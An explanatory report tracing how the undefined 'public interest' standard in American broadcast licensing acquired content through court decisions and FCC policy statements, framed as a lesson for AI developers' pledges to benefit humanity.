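# How vague public-interest standards in law acquired workable content, and what this means for AI developers' pledges to benefit humanity

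## Vague legal mandates and what makes one workable

A public-interest mandate is a legal instruction to officials to act for the good of the public, in words such as "the public interest" or "the general welfare". Constitutions and statutes in many countries contain such mandates, most of them undefined. An undefined mandate is an indeterminate standard, a legal test whose words alone do not settle most of the cases officials must decide under it. Courts, agencies and legislatures have tried to give such standards content in various ways, with uneven results.

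The licensing of American broadcasters is among the most disputed examples. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has licensed radio and television stations since 1934. Under section 307 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 307), it must grant a licence "if public convenience, interest, or necessity will be served thereby". The neighbouring provisions add little. They require the Commission to distribute stations fairly among states and communities, limit broadcasting licences to eight years, and apply much the same test to renewals. The section does not settle whether a station that plays dance records all day serves the public better than one that carries sermons, or how much news is enough.

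Developers of artificial intelligence have adopted similar language. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026) set three of their pledges side by side, as they stood in October 2025. Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI declares in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits the company "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The pledges may differ in legal force, but their wording is nearly interchangeable, and none includes a measure of benefit. Lawyers have long worked on phrases like these, and their methods, including the ones that failed, can help show how a pledge to benefit humanity might become concrete.

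### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards by when someone decides their content. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because its content is set before anyone drives, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because a judge works out what it required after the accident. Even a long statute that lists twenty factors is a standard if it leaves judges to decide how much weight each factor gets.

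Broadcasting law has had both. *Defining the Public Interest in Terms of Regulatory Necessity* (Shorenstein and Veraldi, 2003) describes an ownership rule that the FCC enforced for decades alongside the licensing test. From 1954, no one could own more than seven AM radio stations, seven FM stations and seven television stations, so anyone could check compliance by counting an owner's stations.

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives an influential economic account of the choice between the two forms, starting from the costs of working out what the law requires. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers must research and bargain in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because each person who wants to comply, and each adjudicator who later judges the conduct, must work out how it applies to the facts. A standard therefore postpones much of the cost until a case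 arises, and avoids most of that cost if few cases ever do.

Some invented figures make the trade-off visible. Suppose that writing a good rule costs $1,000,000 and applying it costs $1,000 a time, while enacting a standard costs $100,000 and applying it costs $21,000 a time. The rule costs $900,000 more at the start and saves $20,000 on each use, so the two break even at

900,000 ÷ 20,000 = 45 uses.

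The standard is far cheaper over ten uses, at $310,000 against $1,010,000 for the rule, but over 500 uses it costs $10,600,000 against the rule's $1,500,000. How quickly conditions change matters as much as the number of cases. If ten cases arise each year, the rule has to stay right for four and a half years to recover its extra cost, and in a fast-moving industry it may not.

The totals change again if early decisions settle later ones. Suppose the first 20 of the 500 cases cost $21,000 each and answer the recurring questions, so that the other 480 cost $1,000 each. The standard then costs $1,000,000 in all, which is less than the rule, but the saving disappears if later cases are as open as the first. Much of the argument for leaving a phrase vague rests on the hope that it will gain content with experience.

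Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule whose requirements they can find out cheaply than with a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. A small station owner who cannot afford lawyers will guess or copy nearby stations, so even a wise interpretation of a standard may have little effect on what stations broadcast.

Rules are also flawed, because they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Under the FCC's ownership limit, someone with seven small-town AM stations could not buy an eighth, while someone with seven in the largest cities could keep them all. In the mid-1980s the Commission raised the limit to twelve and barred any owner's television stations from reaching more than 25 per cent of the nation's television households. This audience limit addressed the actual worry more directly, but reach was harder to measure than the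 number of stations.

### Why legislators leave the content open

The most defensible reason for writing a vague mandate is that legislators don't yet know enough to write a precise one, and early American radio law shows how strong that reason can be. *The "Public Interest" Standard* (Krasnow and Goodman, 1998) traces the history from the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress passed after the sinking of the Titanic. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce and Labor to license any citizen who asked, because legislators presumed that there were enough frequencies for everyone who needed one. The rule was clear and easy to apply, but within about a decade it was plainly the wrong one.

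Radio stations multiplied in the early 1920s and drowned each other out. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, tried to bring order, but a court held in 1923 that he could not turn an applicant away, though he could choose the station's frequency and hours. Another court held in 1926 that he could not keep a station to a precise wavelength either. Senator Clarence Dill, who co-wrote the Act that followed, complained that Hoover had licensed everybody who applied, and "that has brought the present chaos". Congress wanted the new Act to last longer than the law it replaced, so it chose a broad delegation, which gives an agency power to decide what the statute leaves open.

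The FCC later defended its latitude on the same ground, writing that the "Commission was not created solely to provide certainty" (quoted in Brotman, 2017, *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation*). The argument is fair, though an agency has an obvious interest in reading its mandate that way.

Vague words also let people who disagree support the same bill. In 1925 Hoover told a national conference of the radio industry and government that the ether was a public medium and that "its use must be for public benefit". The delegates generally endorsed the idea and recommended legislation, but then they deadlocked, apparently because nobody could produce an acceptable definition.

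Brotman recounts that religious, educational and labour groups wanted Congress to treat stations as common carriers, businesses that must serve all comers, so that anyone could buy airtime. Commercial broadcasters wanted control over their own programmes and the freedom to form national networks. Congress refused to make stations common carriers, but in return it required broadcasters to act as trustees for everyone the licensing system kept off the air. Brotman calls this a compromise, but it favoured the broadcasters, who received a definite exemption in exchange for a vaguely worded duty.

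A less flattering explanation is that legislators want credit for protecting the public but would rather have an agency refuse the licences and take the blame. This is plausible but hard to prove, because few legislators would admit it on the record. For radio, the direct testimony is about changing technology and deadlock, while blame-shifting is an inference from what Congress stood to gain.

### From the railways to radio

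The wording came from railway regulation. Newton Minow, who became chairman of the FCC in 1961, asked the long-retired Dill what legislators had meant by "the public interest". Dill replied, in an account reproduced by Shorenstein and Veraldi, that he and his colleagues needed a legal standard for choosing among applicants because there were not enough channels for all of them. A young man on the committee staff who had worked at the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, suggested the phrase used there, "public interest, convenience and necessity". "That sounded pretty good, so we decided we would use it, too", Dill recalled.

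The anecdote deserves some caution. Dill was speaking more than thirty years after the event, and this version comes secondhand from Minow, who published it in a 1995 book. Retellings differ on whether the young man was on the committee's staff or was a lawyer on loan from the railway regulator. Brotman notes that the legislative history of the 1927 Act does not explain where the phrase came from.

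There is little doubt that the phrase was borrowed. Krasnow and Goodman trace it to an Illinois railway statute of 1887, which Congress adapted in the federal Transportation Act of 1920. Both drew on *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1876 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed states to regulate private property whose use was "affected with a public interest". Telephone companies came under the same regime, partly because their wires ran along railway lines.

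In railway law, "necessity" had a fairly definite meaning. A company that wanted to offer a service where one already existed had to show that it was needed, on the theory that customers would otherwise pay for construction that did not benefit them. Officials could judge the need using evidence about traffic and cost. Dill and his colleagues took the phrase from railway regulation and applied it to broadcasting, where the question of need hardly arose because the business was competitive and Congress had made no general presumption against competition in it. Shorenstein and Veraldi write that "necessity" went undefined and was largely forgotten. In the 1980s the FCC asked Congress to remove "convenience" and "necessity" as superfluous, but Congress did not.

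In the Radio Act of 1927, Congress created the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, and directed it to license a station when "the public interest, convenience, or necessity would be served". The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the agency but kept nearly all of the broadcasting provisions. Neither act defined the phrase, and the drafting was casual, with the order of the three nouns and the conjunction between them changing from section to section. In the present text of section 307, a single paragraph on the length of licences uses both "and" and "or", although on a literal reading "and" would require three showings and "or" only one. One commentator quoted by Brotman thought the phrase meant about as little as the drafters could get away with, since the Constitution requires that an agency have some standard to guide it. The Supreme Court nonetheless upheld the standard.

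### Five tests of workable content

A vague standard can still become workable if someone supplies the missing content. This report uses five tests to judge whether that has happened and to compare methods. No court applies them as a list.

1. Guidance beforehand: a person who wants to comply can find out what compliance requires before acting, at a bearable cost.
2. Like cases alike: two applicants with the same relevant facts get the same answer, even from different officials in different years.
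3. The possibility of failing: some conduct that people in the field might actually engage in falls short.
4. Outside checking: someone other than the decision-maker can get at the evidence and show that a decision was wrong.
5. Fidelity to purpose: the content still serves the end for which the legislature granted the power.

The last test is needed because an arbitrary rule can easily pass the others. If the FCC gave each channel to the applicant whose name came first in the alphabet, listeners would gain nothing. Yet everyone would know the result in advance, identical cases would come out the same way, most applicants would lose, and any listener could verify the decision.

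Brotman reports that the FCC has historically granted licence renewals with few exceptions. This could mean that the public-interest standard demands nothing, or that nearly every station meets it. One can tell which by looking for conduct that would have cost a station its licence, and for signs that station owners knew this and avoided it.

Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. A numerical rule gives clearer guidance and is easier to check, but it tends to lose some fidelity, as the seven-station limit did. Each test is a matter of degree, and a method can do well on three and badly on the rest.

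Several of the tests closely resemble ideas in the work of the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller (1964) imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. The blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists these as deciding every issue ad hoc; making rules that are secret, retroactive, unintelligible, contradictory, impossible to follow or constantly changing; and announcing one rule but administering another. Reversed, these failures become eight conditions of legality. The table uses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's names for them.

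| Test | Nearest of Fuller's conditions | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance beforehand | Publicity, prospectivity, intelligibility, stability | The test also counts the cost of finding out |
| Like cases alike | Generality, consistency | Fuller's consistency concerns contradictory rules; the test covers contradictory decisions under one phrase |
| Possibility of failing | None; practicability is the mirror image | Fuller objected to laws that nobody can obey; the test excludes laws that nobody can break |
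| Outside checking | Congruence of declared rule and official action | The test requires that an outsider be able to detect a mismatch |
| Fidelity to purpose | None | Fuller presented his conditions as neutral towards a law's aims |

Waldron thinks Fuller's list, which concerns the form of laws, needs a companion list of procedural requirements, such as a hearing where people can confront the evidence against them and argue their side. Outside checking belongs largely on this second list.

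The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held in 1944 that government must act under rules "fixed and announced before-hand". Section 307 plainly fails that demand, so on this strict view of legality there would be no need to test it further. Against such theories, the same entry cites a 1969 work in which the administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis used words like "extravagant" and "absurd" for the idea that official discretion is inherently arbitrary. Davis's position is the better one for present purposes, because every indeterminate standard would fail Hayek's demand on the day of its enactment, however much content officials added afterwards. The five tests apply to whatever content a standard has at a given date, so a phrase that fails them in one decade can pass in another.

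Lawyers have since applied Fuller's ideas to the study of agencies. In *The Morality of Administrative Law*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2018) argue that American administrative law has developed its own morality over many decades, one close to Fuller's, though they do not celebrate all the resulting doctrines.

Fuller used the FCC's comparative licensing, the procedure for choosing among rivals for the same channel, as an example of a "polycentric" problem. The parts of such a problem depend on one another, so settling one changes the right answer to the rest. Fuller thought trial-like proceedings were a poor way to handle these problems. If he was right, even a large number of decided licence cases would not have given the public interest much content. But Botein (1972) pointed out in *Comparative Broadcast Licensing Procedures and the Rule of Law* that Fuller never tested this criticism against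 what the FCC actually did.

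## How courts drew limits from a statute's purpose and context

The American Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine, courts have long held that Congress may not pass that power to anyone else. Applied strictly, the doctrine would threaten section 307, because an agency that decides what serves "public convenience, interest, or necessity" seems to be making law. The Supreme Court avoided that result by interpreting the phrase in light of the rest of the statute. Between 1932 and 1943, the justices used this method to give the public interest some of its first binding content.

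### The intelligible-principle test

The test that a delegation must pass comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). In the Tariff Act of 1922, Congress declared that import duties should equal the difference between an article's production costs abroad and in the United States. It left the executive branch to investigate those costs and adjust the duties as those costs changed. The Court upheld the scheme, ruling that Congress may seek help from the other branches if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. In practice, Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

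Officials can at least try to measure a difference in production costs, but they have no comparable way to measure the public interest. This made the phrase an obvious one to challenge for anyone who had lost a case under it.

### Reading the phrase in its statute

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection in *New York Central Securities Corporation v. United States* (1932). The New York Central Railroad wanted to lease two railways in which it already owned most of the stock. The Transportation Act of 1920 allowed the Interstate Commerce Commission to approve such a deal if it would be "in the public interest". A minority shareholder argued that Congress had supplied no intelligible principle and had given conflicting guidance. One part of the Act protected competition in railway mergers, while another exempted approved deals from the antitrust laws.

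Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered that the phrase was not "a mere general reference to public welfare". He started with the Act's purpose. Earlier railway policy had mainly aimed to prevent abuses such as excessive rates, but Congress designed the 1920 Act to secure adequate service. Hughes then looked at other wording in the Act, such as "the transportation needs of the public". He concluded that "public interest" here referred to adequate transport, the economy and efficiency it depends on, and the best use of railway facilities. On this reading, a railway's promise to build a hospital would presumably not justify approving its lease, even if the hospital would do a lot of good. Hughes left it to the Commission to decide whether joining these particular lines would prevent waste and improve service.

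A year later the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to radio, in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933). A station in Gary, Indiana, wanted a frequency that two Chicago stations shared. Gary was a steel town of about 110,000 people, in a region where most residents were foreign-born. Its only station broadcast programmes for Hungarian, Polish, Croatian and other listeners, and safety talks for steelworkers. One Chicago station carried mostly commercial programmes, many of them from a national network. The other belonged to a church and carried only sermons, religious music and talks about the church's work. Chicago listeners could get both kinds of programme elsewhere. The Commission gave Gary the frequency and ended both Chicago licences, against the recommendation of the examiner who had heard the evidence.

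The Chicago owners argued that they had given good service and broken no regulation. Hughes, again writing for the Court, upheld the Commission. He wrote that the standard did not give the Commission unlimited power, because officials had to interpret the words by their context, by the nature of radio, and by the scope, character and quality of the services on offer. They also had to consider the fair claims of existing stations.

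Much of the justification for the transfer came from a neighbouring provision. In 1928 Congress had ordered a fair allocation of broadcasting facilities among the states according to population, and the Commission had built a system of units to measure each state's share. Illinois was 12.49 units over its quota and Indiana was 2.08 units under. The transfer gave Indiana 0.43 units, about a fifth of its shortfall. Without the quota, the Commission would have had to rely much more heavily on a judgment that immigrants in Gary needed their station more than churchgoers in Chicago needed theirs.

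Hughes left it to the Commission to weigh the evidence. In 1930 Congress had limited court review to questions of law, so judges had to accept any finding of fact that had substantial evidence behind it and was not arbitrary. A majority of the appeals court had thought the Chicago stations served the public at least as well as Gary's, but under this limit that opinion did not matter.

A statute's purpose could also widen an agency's freedom, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Pottsville Broadcasting Co* (1940). The FCC had refused a company permission to build a station in Pottsville, Pennsylvania, partly because the agency misunderstood state law. An appeals court sent the case back. The FCC then proposed to compare the company with two rivals that had applied later, but the court ordered it to reconsider the company's application on the original record.

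Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, sided with the FCC. He inferred the Communications Act's purpose from a widespread fear that monopolies would dominate broadcasting. He also noted that no licence could run for more than three years or create any right beyond its term. Congress evidently wanted to keep control of a changing industry, so he let the FCC choose its own procedures, including whether to hear rival applicants together. He called the public-interest standard a "supple instrument for the exercise of discretion".

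In *Sanders Brothers*, another case from 1940, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FCC did not have to weigh the harm a new station would do to a rival's business unless it also affected the public interest. A station owner who feared competition therefore had to show why listeners would suffer too.

The most ambitious use of the method came in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), where the U.S. Supreme Court upheld FCC rules on contracts between stations and the national networks. At the end of 1938, 341 of 660 commercial stations had ties to a network, and NBC and CBS controlled more than 85 per cent of night-time broadcasting power. Their contracts usually barred a station from carrying any other network's programmes. In 1939 a smaller network, Mutual, had exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered it to NBC and CBS stations in towns with no other station.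 NBC and CBS invoked their contracts, and thousands of people could not hear the games. After hearing 96 witnesses, the FCC announced that it would refuse a licence to any station whose network contract barred other networks' programmes or lasted more than two years.

The networks argued that the FCC could regulate only technical matters, such as preventing interference between stations. Frankfurter replied that, besides supervising radio traffic, Congress had given the FCC "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". If the public interest covered only engineering, the FCC would have no way to choose between two applicants with adequate equipment and money. He imagined a town with room for two stations, where one owner held both licences and broadcast the same programme on each. That would waste a frequency even though the signals didn't interfere.

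Frankfurter drew the meaning of "public interest" from section 303 of the Act, which directs the FCC to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio". He read the phrase as the listening public's interest in that goal. The same section lets the FCC make special regulations for stations engaged in "chain broadcasting", the term then used for network broadcasting. He also set a limit on the FCC's power, writing that Congress had not authorised it to choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views. But he refused to say whether the network rules would help listeners, because that judgment belonged to the FCC.

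Justice Frank Murphy read the same statute differently and dissented. Section 308 lists what an applicant must tell the FCC, including its citizenship, character, finances and technical qualifications, and does not mention network contracts. Murphy doubted that Congress would have left so large a power to inference. He also quoted the Court's *Sanders Brothers* opinion, which said that the FCC had no supervisory control over programmes or business management. Murphy relied on the Act's specific list, whereas Frankfurter had relied on its broad clauses. Both readings are defensible, which exposes a weakness in the method. Judges must first choose which neighbouring provisions matter, and the statute may not specify them.

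### Why "fair competition" failed

Hughes also wrote the opinion in *Schechter Poultry Corporation v. United States* (1935), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a vague mandate. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade associations draw up "codes of fair competition" for their industries. A code became law when the president approved it, and violating it was a crime. Prosecutors won convictions on eighteen counts against the Schechter company, which slaughtered chickens in Brooklyn. Ten of the counts were for letting customers pick out individual birds, when the poultry code required them to take a coop or half coop as it came.

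Hughes compared the Act with three statutes whose vague standards the Court had accepted.

| Statute | Words | Procedure | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Act, 1920 | "in the public interest" | Notice, hearing, findings based on evidence | Railways |
| Radio Act, 1927 | "public convenience, interest, or necessity" | Hearing and evidence | A limited supply of frequencies |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, 1914 | "unfair methods of competition" | Formal complaint, hearing, findings, court review | Particular business practices, case by case |
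| National Industrial Recovery Act, 1933 | "fair competition" | President's approval, with few required findings | Wages, hours and trade practices across industries |

The wording explains little, because "fair competition" is no vaguer than "public interest". "Unfair competition" even had an established legal meaning, chiefly selling one's goods as a rival's, though the government did not claim that the codes were confined to that meaning. The Court had also accepted "unfair methods of competition" while admitting that nobody could define it precisely.

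Procedure explains more of the difference between the two statutes. A business accused by the Federal Trade Commission could respond to the evidence against it and ask a court to review the result. Under the Recovery Act, the president mainly had to find that a code would tend to carry out the Act's policy, and Hughes dismissed such a finding as "really but a statement of an opinion". Officials had held hearings on the poultry code, but more hearings might not have helped much, because the Act's stated policy ranged from raising purchasing power to conserving natural resources, and almost any code would serve one of those aims.

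The scope of the power is the best explanation. Judges can use a statute's purpose to limit a phrase only if the purpose rules something out. Adequate railway service and the effective use of scarce frequencies both do, but the recovery of the whole economy rules out very little. Hughes relied on both procedure and subject matter without ranking them, and he strongly objected to letting trade groups write laws for their competitors. The 1943 network decision nevertheless fits the explanation from scope. The Court upheld FCC rules that covered a whole industry and rested on no finding about any one applicant, but the rules concerned a single medium.

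### Requiring the agency's own judgment

Even within its field, an agency could lose in court if it did not exercise its own judgment. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. RCA Communications, Inc.* (1953). A company called Mackay wanted to open radiotelegraph circuits to Portugal and the Netherlands, which RCA already served. The FCC found that existing facilities could more than handle the traffic, and it did not find that Mackay would be cheaper or faster. It approved the circuits anyway, reasoning that national policy favoured competition wherever it was "reasonably feasible".

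Frankfurter found no such unqualified policy. Congress had itself restricted competition in communications by requiring companies to pass a public-interest test before they could enter the market. The appeals court had wanted proof of a tangible public benefit, but Frankfurter thought this was too strict, since nobody can forecast the effects of competition in detail. He sent the case back because the FCC had assumed that Congress had already made a judgment it had in fact left to the FCC.

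The FCC could still approve Mackay again if its own experience gave it reasonable grounds to expect some benefit. RCA was therefore assured only of a better explanation. Requiring an explanation still gives outsiders some check on an agency, because a rival or a judge can challenge the reasons it puts on the record.

### Loper Bright and Consumers' Research

From 1984 to 2024, courts reviewing agencies followed *Chevron* deference. If a statute was ambiguous, they accepted any permissible reading by the agency, even if they would have read the statute differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Court that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to use their own judgment on questions of law. They may still learn from an agency's reading, especially one that dates from the statute's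 enactment and has stayed consistent since.

The decision probably affects the public-interest standard less than it affects other ambiguous statutes. Roberts recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion on purpose, through flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then set the limits of that discretion and check that the agency has reasoned its way to a decision within them. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that *Chevron* had never governed such policy choices. "Public interest" looks like a flexible term too, although Roberts did not list it. If the network dispute of 1943 arose today, a judge would decide independently whether the FCC had any power over network contracts. If it did, the FCC would still choose which contracts to forbid, and would have to give its reasons.

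In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a challenge to the delegation itself. Since 1996 Congress has required telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC sets the rate every quarter, and for early 2022 it chose 25.2 per cent of the relevant revenue. The challengers called these payments a tax and argued that Congress must put a definite limit, such as a numerical cap, on any tax an agency collects.

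Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, applied the ordinary intelligible-principle test and upheld the scheme. Congress had told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programme, which she read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. According to the legal news site SCOTUSblog, she accepted that this word was not enough by itself, because what is sufficient depends on what the programme covers. She found those limits in neighbouring provisions, which allow the FCC to subsidise only services that are affordable, that most households already buy, and that are essential to education, public health or safety.

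The statute also lets the FCC add principles that it considers necessary to protect "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The challengers thought this let the agency rewrite its own powers. Kagan pointed out that any addition must be consistent with the rest of the statute, so the FCC cannot use the phrase to change who receives subsidies or what the subsidies pay for.

### The case that these phrases transfer lawmaking

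The shareholder in the 1932 railway case had called the public interest an "essentially legislative concept", and critics of delegation still make much the same argument. They say that choosing between programmes for immigrant steelworkers and programmes for churchgoers means choosing whose interests count more, and that voters can remove legislators who choose badly but not commissioners. Murphy's objection was narrower. He accepted that Congress could give the FCC power over the networks and denied only that it had done so. He thought regulating a medium that rivalled the press and the pulpit called for a clear decision from Congress.

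Justice Neil Gorsuch made the constitutional argument in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). He wrote that when Congress regulates private conduct, it must make the policy decisions itself but may leave others to fill in details or find facts. He dissented again in the 2025 case, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

Frankfurter wrote one reply in 1943, arguing that an itemised list of powers would have limited the FCC to the problems Congress could foresee in a fast-changing industry. The failure of the 1912 Radio Act supports his point. Kagan added that a numerical limit may not restrain anyone. The challengers' rule would uphold a statute with an absurdly high cap but strike down one with tight limits expressed in words, and it would endanger many other federal statutes.

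These replies work better for the subsidy fund than for broadcast licences. Congress wrote real conditions into the 1996 law, but much of the content that judges found in the licensing standard came from phrases like "larger and more effective use", which are nearly as vague as "public interest". Choosing among kinds of broadcasting is a policy decision, as the critics say, but that doesn't mean the agency can do as it likes, since RCA persuaded the justices to send one of its decisions back.

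### What the method yields

Judges using this method mostly told the FCC which factors it had to consider. These were the quality of service, the effective use of frequencies and their fair distribution among communities. The FCC could not choose applicants based on their politics, and it did not have to protect a station from competition merely because the station would lose money.

Those limits allowed either outcome in the Gary case. The examiner and most of the appeals judges favoured the Chicago stations, and the Commission favoured Gary. Since the Supreme Court would not reweigh the evidence, it would probably have upheld a decision for Chicago too. A station owner who read all these opinions would know which arguments to bring to a hearing, but not how much local news or religious programming was enough to keep a licence. Only the Commission could specify those amounts, through its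 own statements and numbers.

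## How the broadcasting agency turned the phrase into statements and numbers

The Federal Radio Commission published its first general account of the public-interest standard in August 1928. Over the next fifty years, it and its successor, the FCC, moved from broad principles to lists of programme types and then to percentages. In the 1980s the FCC withdrew most of this guidance, although Congress had not changed the standard's wording.

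### The first principles

In July 1928 the Commission called 164 stations to hearings where each had to justify staying on the air. Kahn (1984), in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, reports that the hearings reduced the number of broadcasters by 62, and that fewer than half of the 164 stations came through unharmed. The Commission explained the principles behind these decisions only afterwards, on 23 August, so the owners had no general statement to follow at the hearings.

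The statement did not define the phrase precisely, because the Commission expected the Supreme Court to do so case by case. Some of its principles were easy to check, such as the requirements that a station keep within 500 cycles of its assigned frequency and announce a regular schedule. Others depended on local conditions. The Commission disapproved of big-city stations that mainly played phonograph records, since listeners could buy the records themselves, but it was more tolerant in small towns where stations had little else to broadcast. It thought advertisements that quoted prices usually annoyed listeners, but conceded that in places such as Iowa they might serve as a kind of local market.

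The Commission also called the test comparative, meaning that stations giving the least service had to make way for those giving the most. An owner therefore could not tell how much service was enough without knowing what rivals would offer.

In its 1929 *Great Lakes* decision, on a dispute among Chicago-area stations over technical facilities, the Commission explained whom a station should serve. It compared stations to suppliers of water or electricity, whose duties are to the consumer, and rejected a comparison with telephone companies, which must carry anyone's message. It said a station should meet the "tastes, needs, and desires of all substantial groups" of listeners through a well-rounded mix of music, religion, education, news and public discussion, but refused to say how many hours each type of program should get.

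An owner could now plan a schedule with some idea of what officials wanted. But the standard disadvantaged stations devoted to a single faith or cause, which the Commission called "propaganda stations". The Commission said there was no room on the air for every school of thought to have its own station, and it gave the propaganda stations already operating inferior frequencies or limited hours. That made some sense while there were few stations, but it meant a station could be valuable to its own listeners and still do badly under the standard.

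### Two stations that lost their licences

KFKB in Milford, Kansas, was one of the most popular stations in the country. It belonged in practice to John Brinkley, who had bought his medical degrees from diploma mills and made his name implanting goat glands in men who wanted to recover their sexual vigour. For three half-hours a day, he diagnosed listeners on air from their letters. On one day in April 1930, he prescribed for 44 people and told all but ten of them to buy his numbered medicines. His hospital and an association of druggists who sold the medicines provided about 91 per cent of the station's income over three months.

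The Commission voted three to two against renewing the licence. It found that Brinkley endangered public health by prescribing for patients he had never seen, and that he ran the station for his own benefit. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1931. It held that the Commission had not censored Brinkley, because it had not inspected his programmes before broadcast and had considered only his past conduct.

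The Commission also refused to renew the licence of KGEF, the Los Angeles station of Trinity Methodist Church. The church's minister, Bob Shuler, used the station to attack Catholics, Jews, judges and city officials. He once announced that he had damaging information about an unnamed man and would reveal it unless someone contributed $100, and several people paid. The examiner who heard the case recommended renewal, but the Commission overruled him, partly because it found Shuler's broadcasts sensational rather than instructive. The appeals court upheld the refusal in 1932.

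These cases proved that a station could fail the standard. Brinkley's case gave other owners fairly clear guidance, since anyone could understand the objection to selling medicine to strangers by radio. Shuler's case was less helpful, because an owner could not know in advance how sensational a broadcast could be before it failed. Such refusals later became rare. Kahn notes that when the FCC did deny renewal over programmes, there were other issues too, particularly false statements to the Commission, and the courts tended to rely on those other issues.

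### The Blue Book

By 1945 the FCC had found that many stations promised one kind of service in their applications and broadcast another. It responded in March 1946 with a report on stations' public-service duties, called the Blue Book because of its cover. Charles Siepmann, one of the report's three main contributors, had been an executive at the British Broadcasting Corporation.

The Blue Book named four things the FCC would examine when a licence came up for renewal: local live programmes, discussion of public issues, excessive advertising, and "sustaining" programmes, which had no sponsor. The FCC valued sustaining programmes because they left room for minority tastes, non-profit groups and experiments that advertisers would not pay for.

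Much of the report dealt with how to measure these things. Under its definitions, a bulletin read by a local announcer did not count as local if most of the text came from a national wire service. The FCC had noticed that some stations improved their reported figures by moving sustaining programmes to the hours after 11 p.m., when few people were listening, so it proposed to count the daytime, the evening and the remaining hours separately. To stop stations preparing a model week for inspection, it would draw seven days at random from across the year, such as a Monday in January or February and a Tuesday in March.

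These were sensible precautions against compliance in form only, and they would have made stations' claims much easier to check. But the Blue Book set no minimum for any type of programme and asked only for a "reasonable proportion" of sustaining programmes.

The FCC also failed to enforce the Blue Book. The report had cited WBAL, a Baltimore station, as an example of a broadcaster whose performance fell short of its promises. A group that included the journalist Drew Pearson applied for WBAL's licence, but in 1951 the FCC renewed it by four votes to two. *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, published later by the federal Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, concluded that the Blue Book had no legal force because the FCC never ratified or rejected it. Station owners had detailed guidance but little reason to fear the consequences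 of ignoring it.

In 1952 the FCC considered a proposal by Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado that every television licence require some time for education. The FCC thought a uniform amount was unrealistic because the right figure depended on the size of the town and the number of stations and schools, among other things. Instead, it reserved certain channels for non-commercial educational stations, which made it easy to see whether a channel was serving its purpose. The FCC still expected commercial stations to carry educational programmes but did not specify how much.

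### The 1960 list

Scandals over rigged quiz shows and bribes for playing records led the FCC to hold 19 days of hearings on programming. In July 1960 it issued a new policy statement listing fourteen elements "usually necessary" to serve a community. They were local self-expression, local talent, children's programmes, religion, education, public affairs, editorials by the licensee, political broadcasts, agriculture, news, weather and market reports, sports, service to minority groups, and entertainment.

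The list reminded owners of audiences they might neglect, but it ruled out very little, because almost any programme fits one of its fourteen headings. The FCC also said the list was neither complete nor fixed. The FCC dropped the Blue Book's preference for unsponsored programmes too, after witnesses argued that sponsorship encouraged stations to carry public affairs. The list's more specific headings could suit some stations badly. Krasnow and Goodman point out that it encouraged big-city stations to include farm programmes.

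The FCC was cautious because the First Amendment protects free speech and section 326 of the Communications Act forbids it to censor broadcasts. It concluded that it could not base a licence on its own opinion of which programmes were good, but could ask how an applicant had decided what to broadcast.

A speech briefly had more effect than the list. In May 1961 Newton Minow, the new chairman, told broadcasters that television was a "vast wasteland" and that he meant to take licence renewals seriously. Kahn writes that networks and stations added public affairs programmes and improved those for children, but that the change lasted no longer than Minow's 28 months in office.

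### Ascertainment

The duty to find out what a community needed became known as ascertainment. Under the 1960 statement, an applicant had to canvass the public, consult local leaders in fields such as education, business, labour and religion, and explain how its proposed programmes responded to what it learned. The FCC warned that it would not accept a schedule drawn up in advance and submitted with praise from local citizens.

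An early case showed that an applicant could fail this requirement. A company applied for an FM station in Elizabeth, New Jersey, without looking into the town's needs, and submitted the same programme plans it had used for towns in Illinois and California. The FCC turned it down although nobody else had applied for the frequency, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in *Henry v. FCC* (1962).

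The requirements then grew more detailed. In 1971 the FCC told applicants, in a question-and-answer primer, to look for community "problems" rather than tastes. The formal rules eventually listed nineteen categories of leader to interview, and from 1976 stations had to continue the process throughout the licence term.

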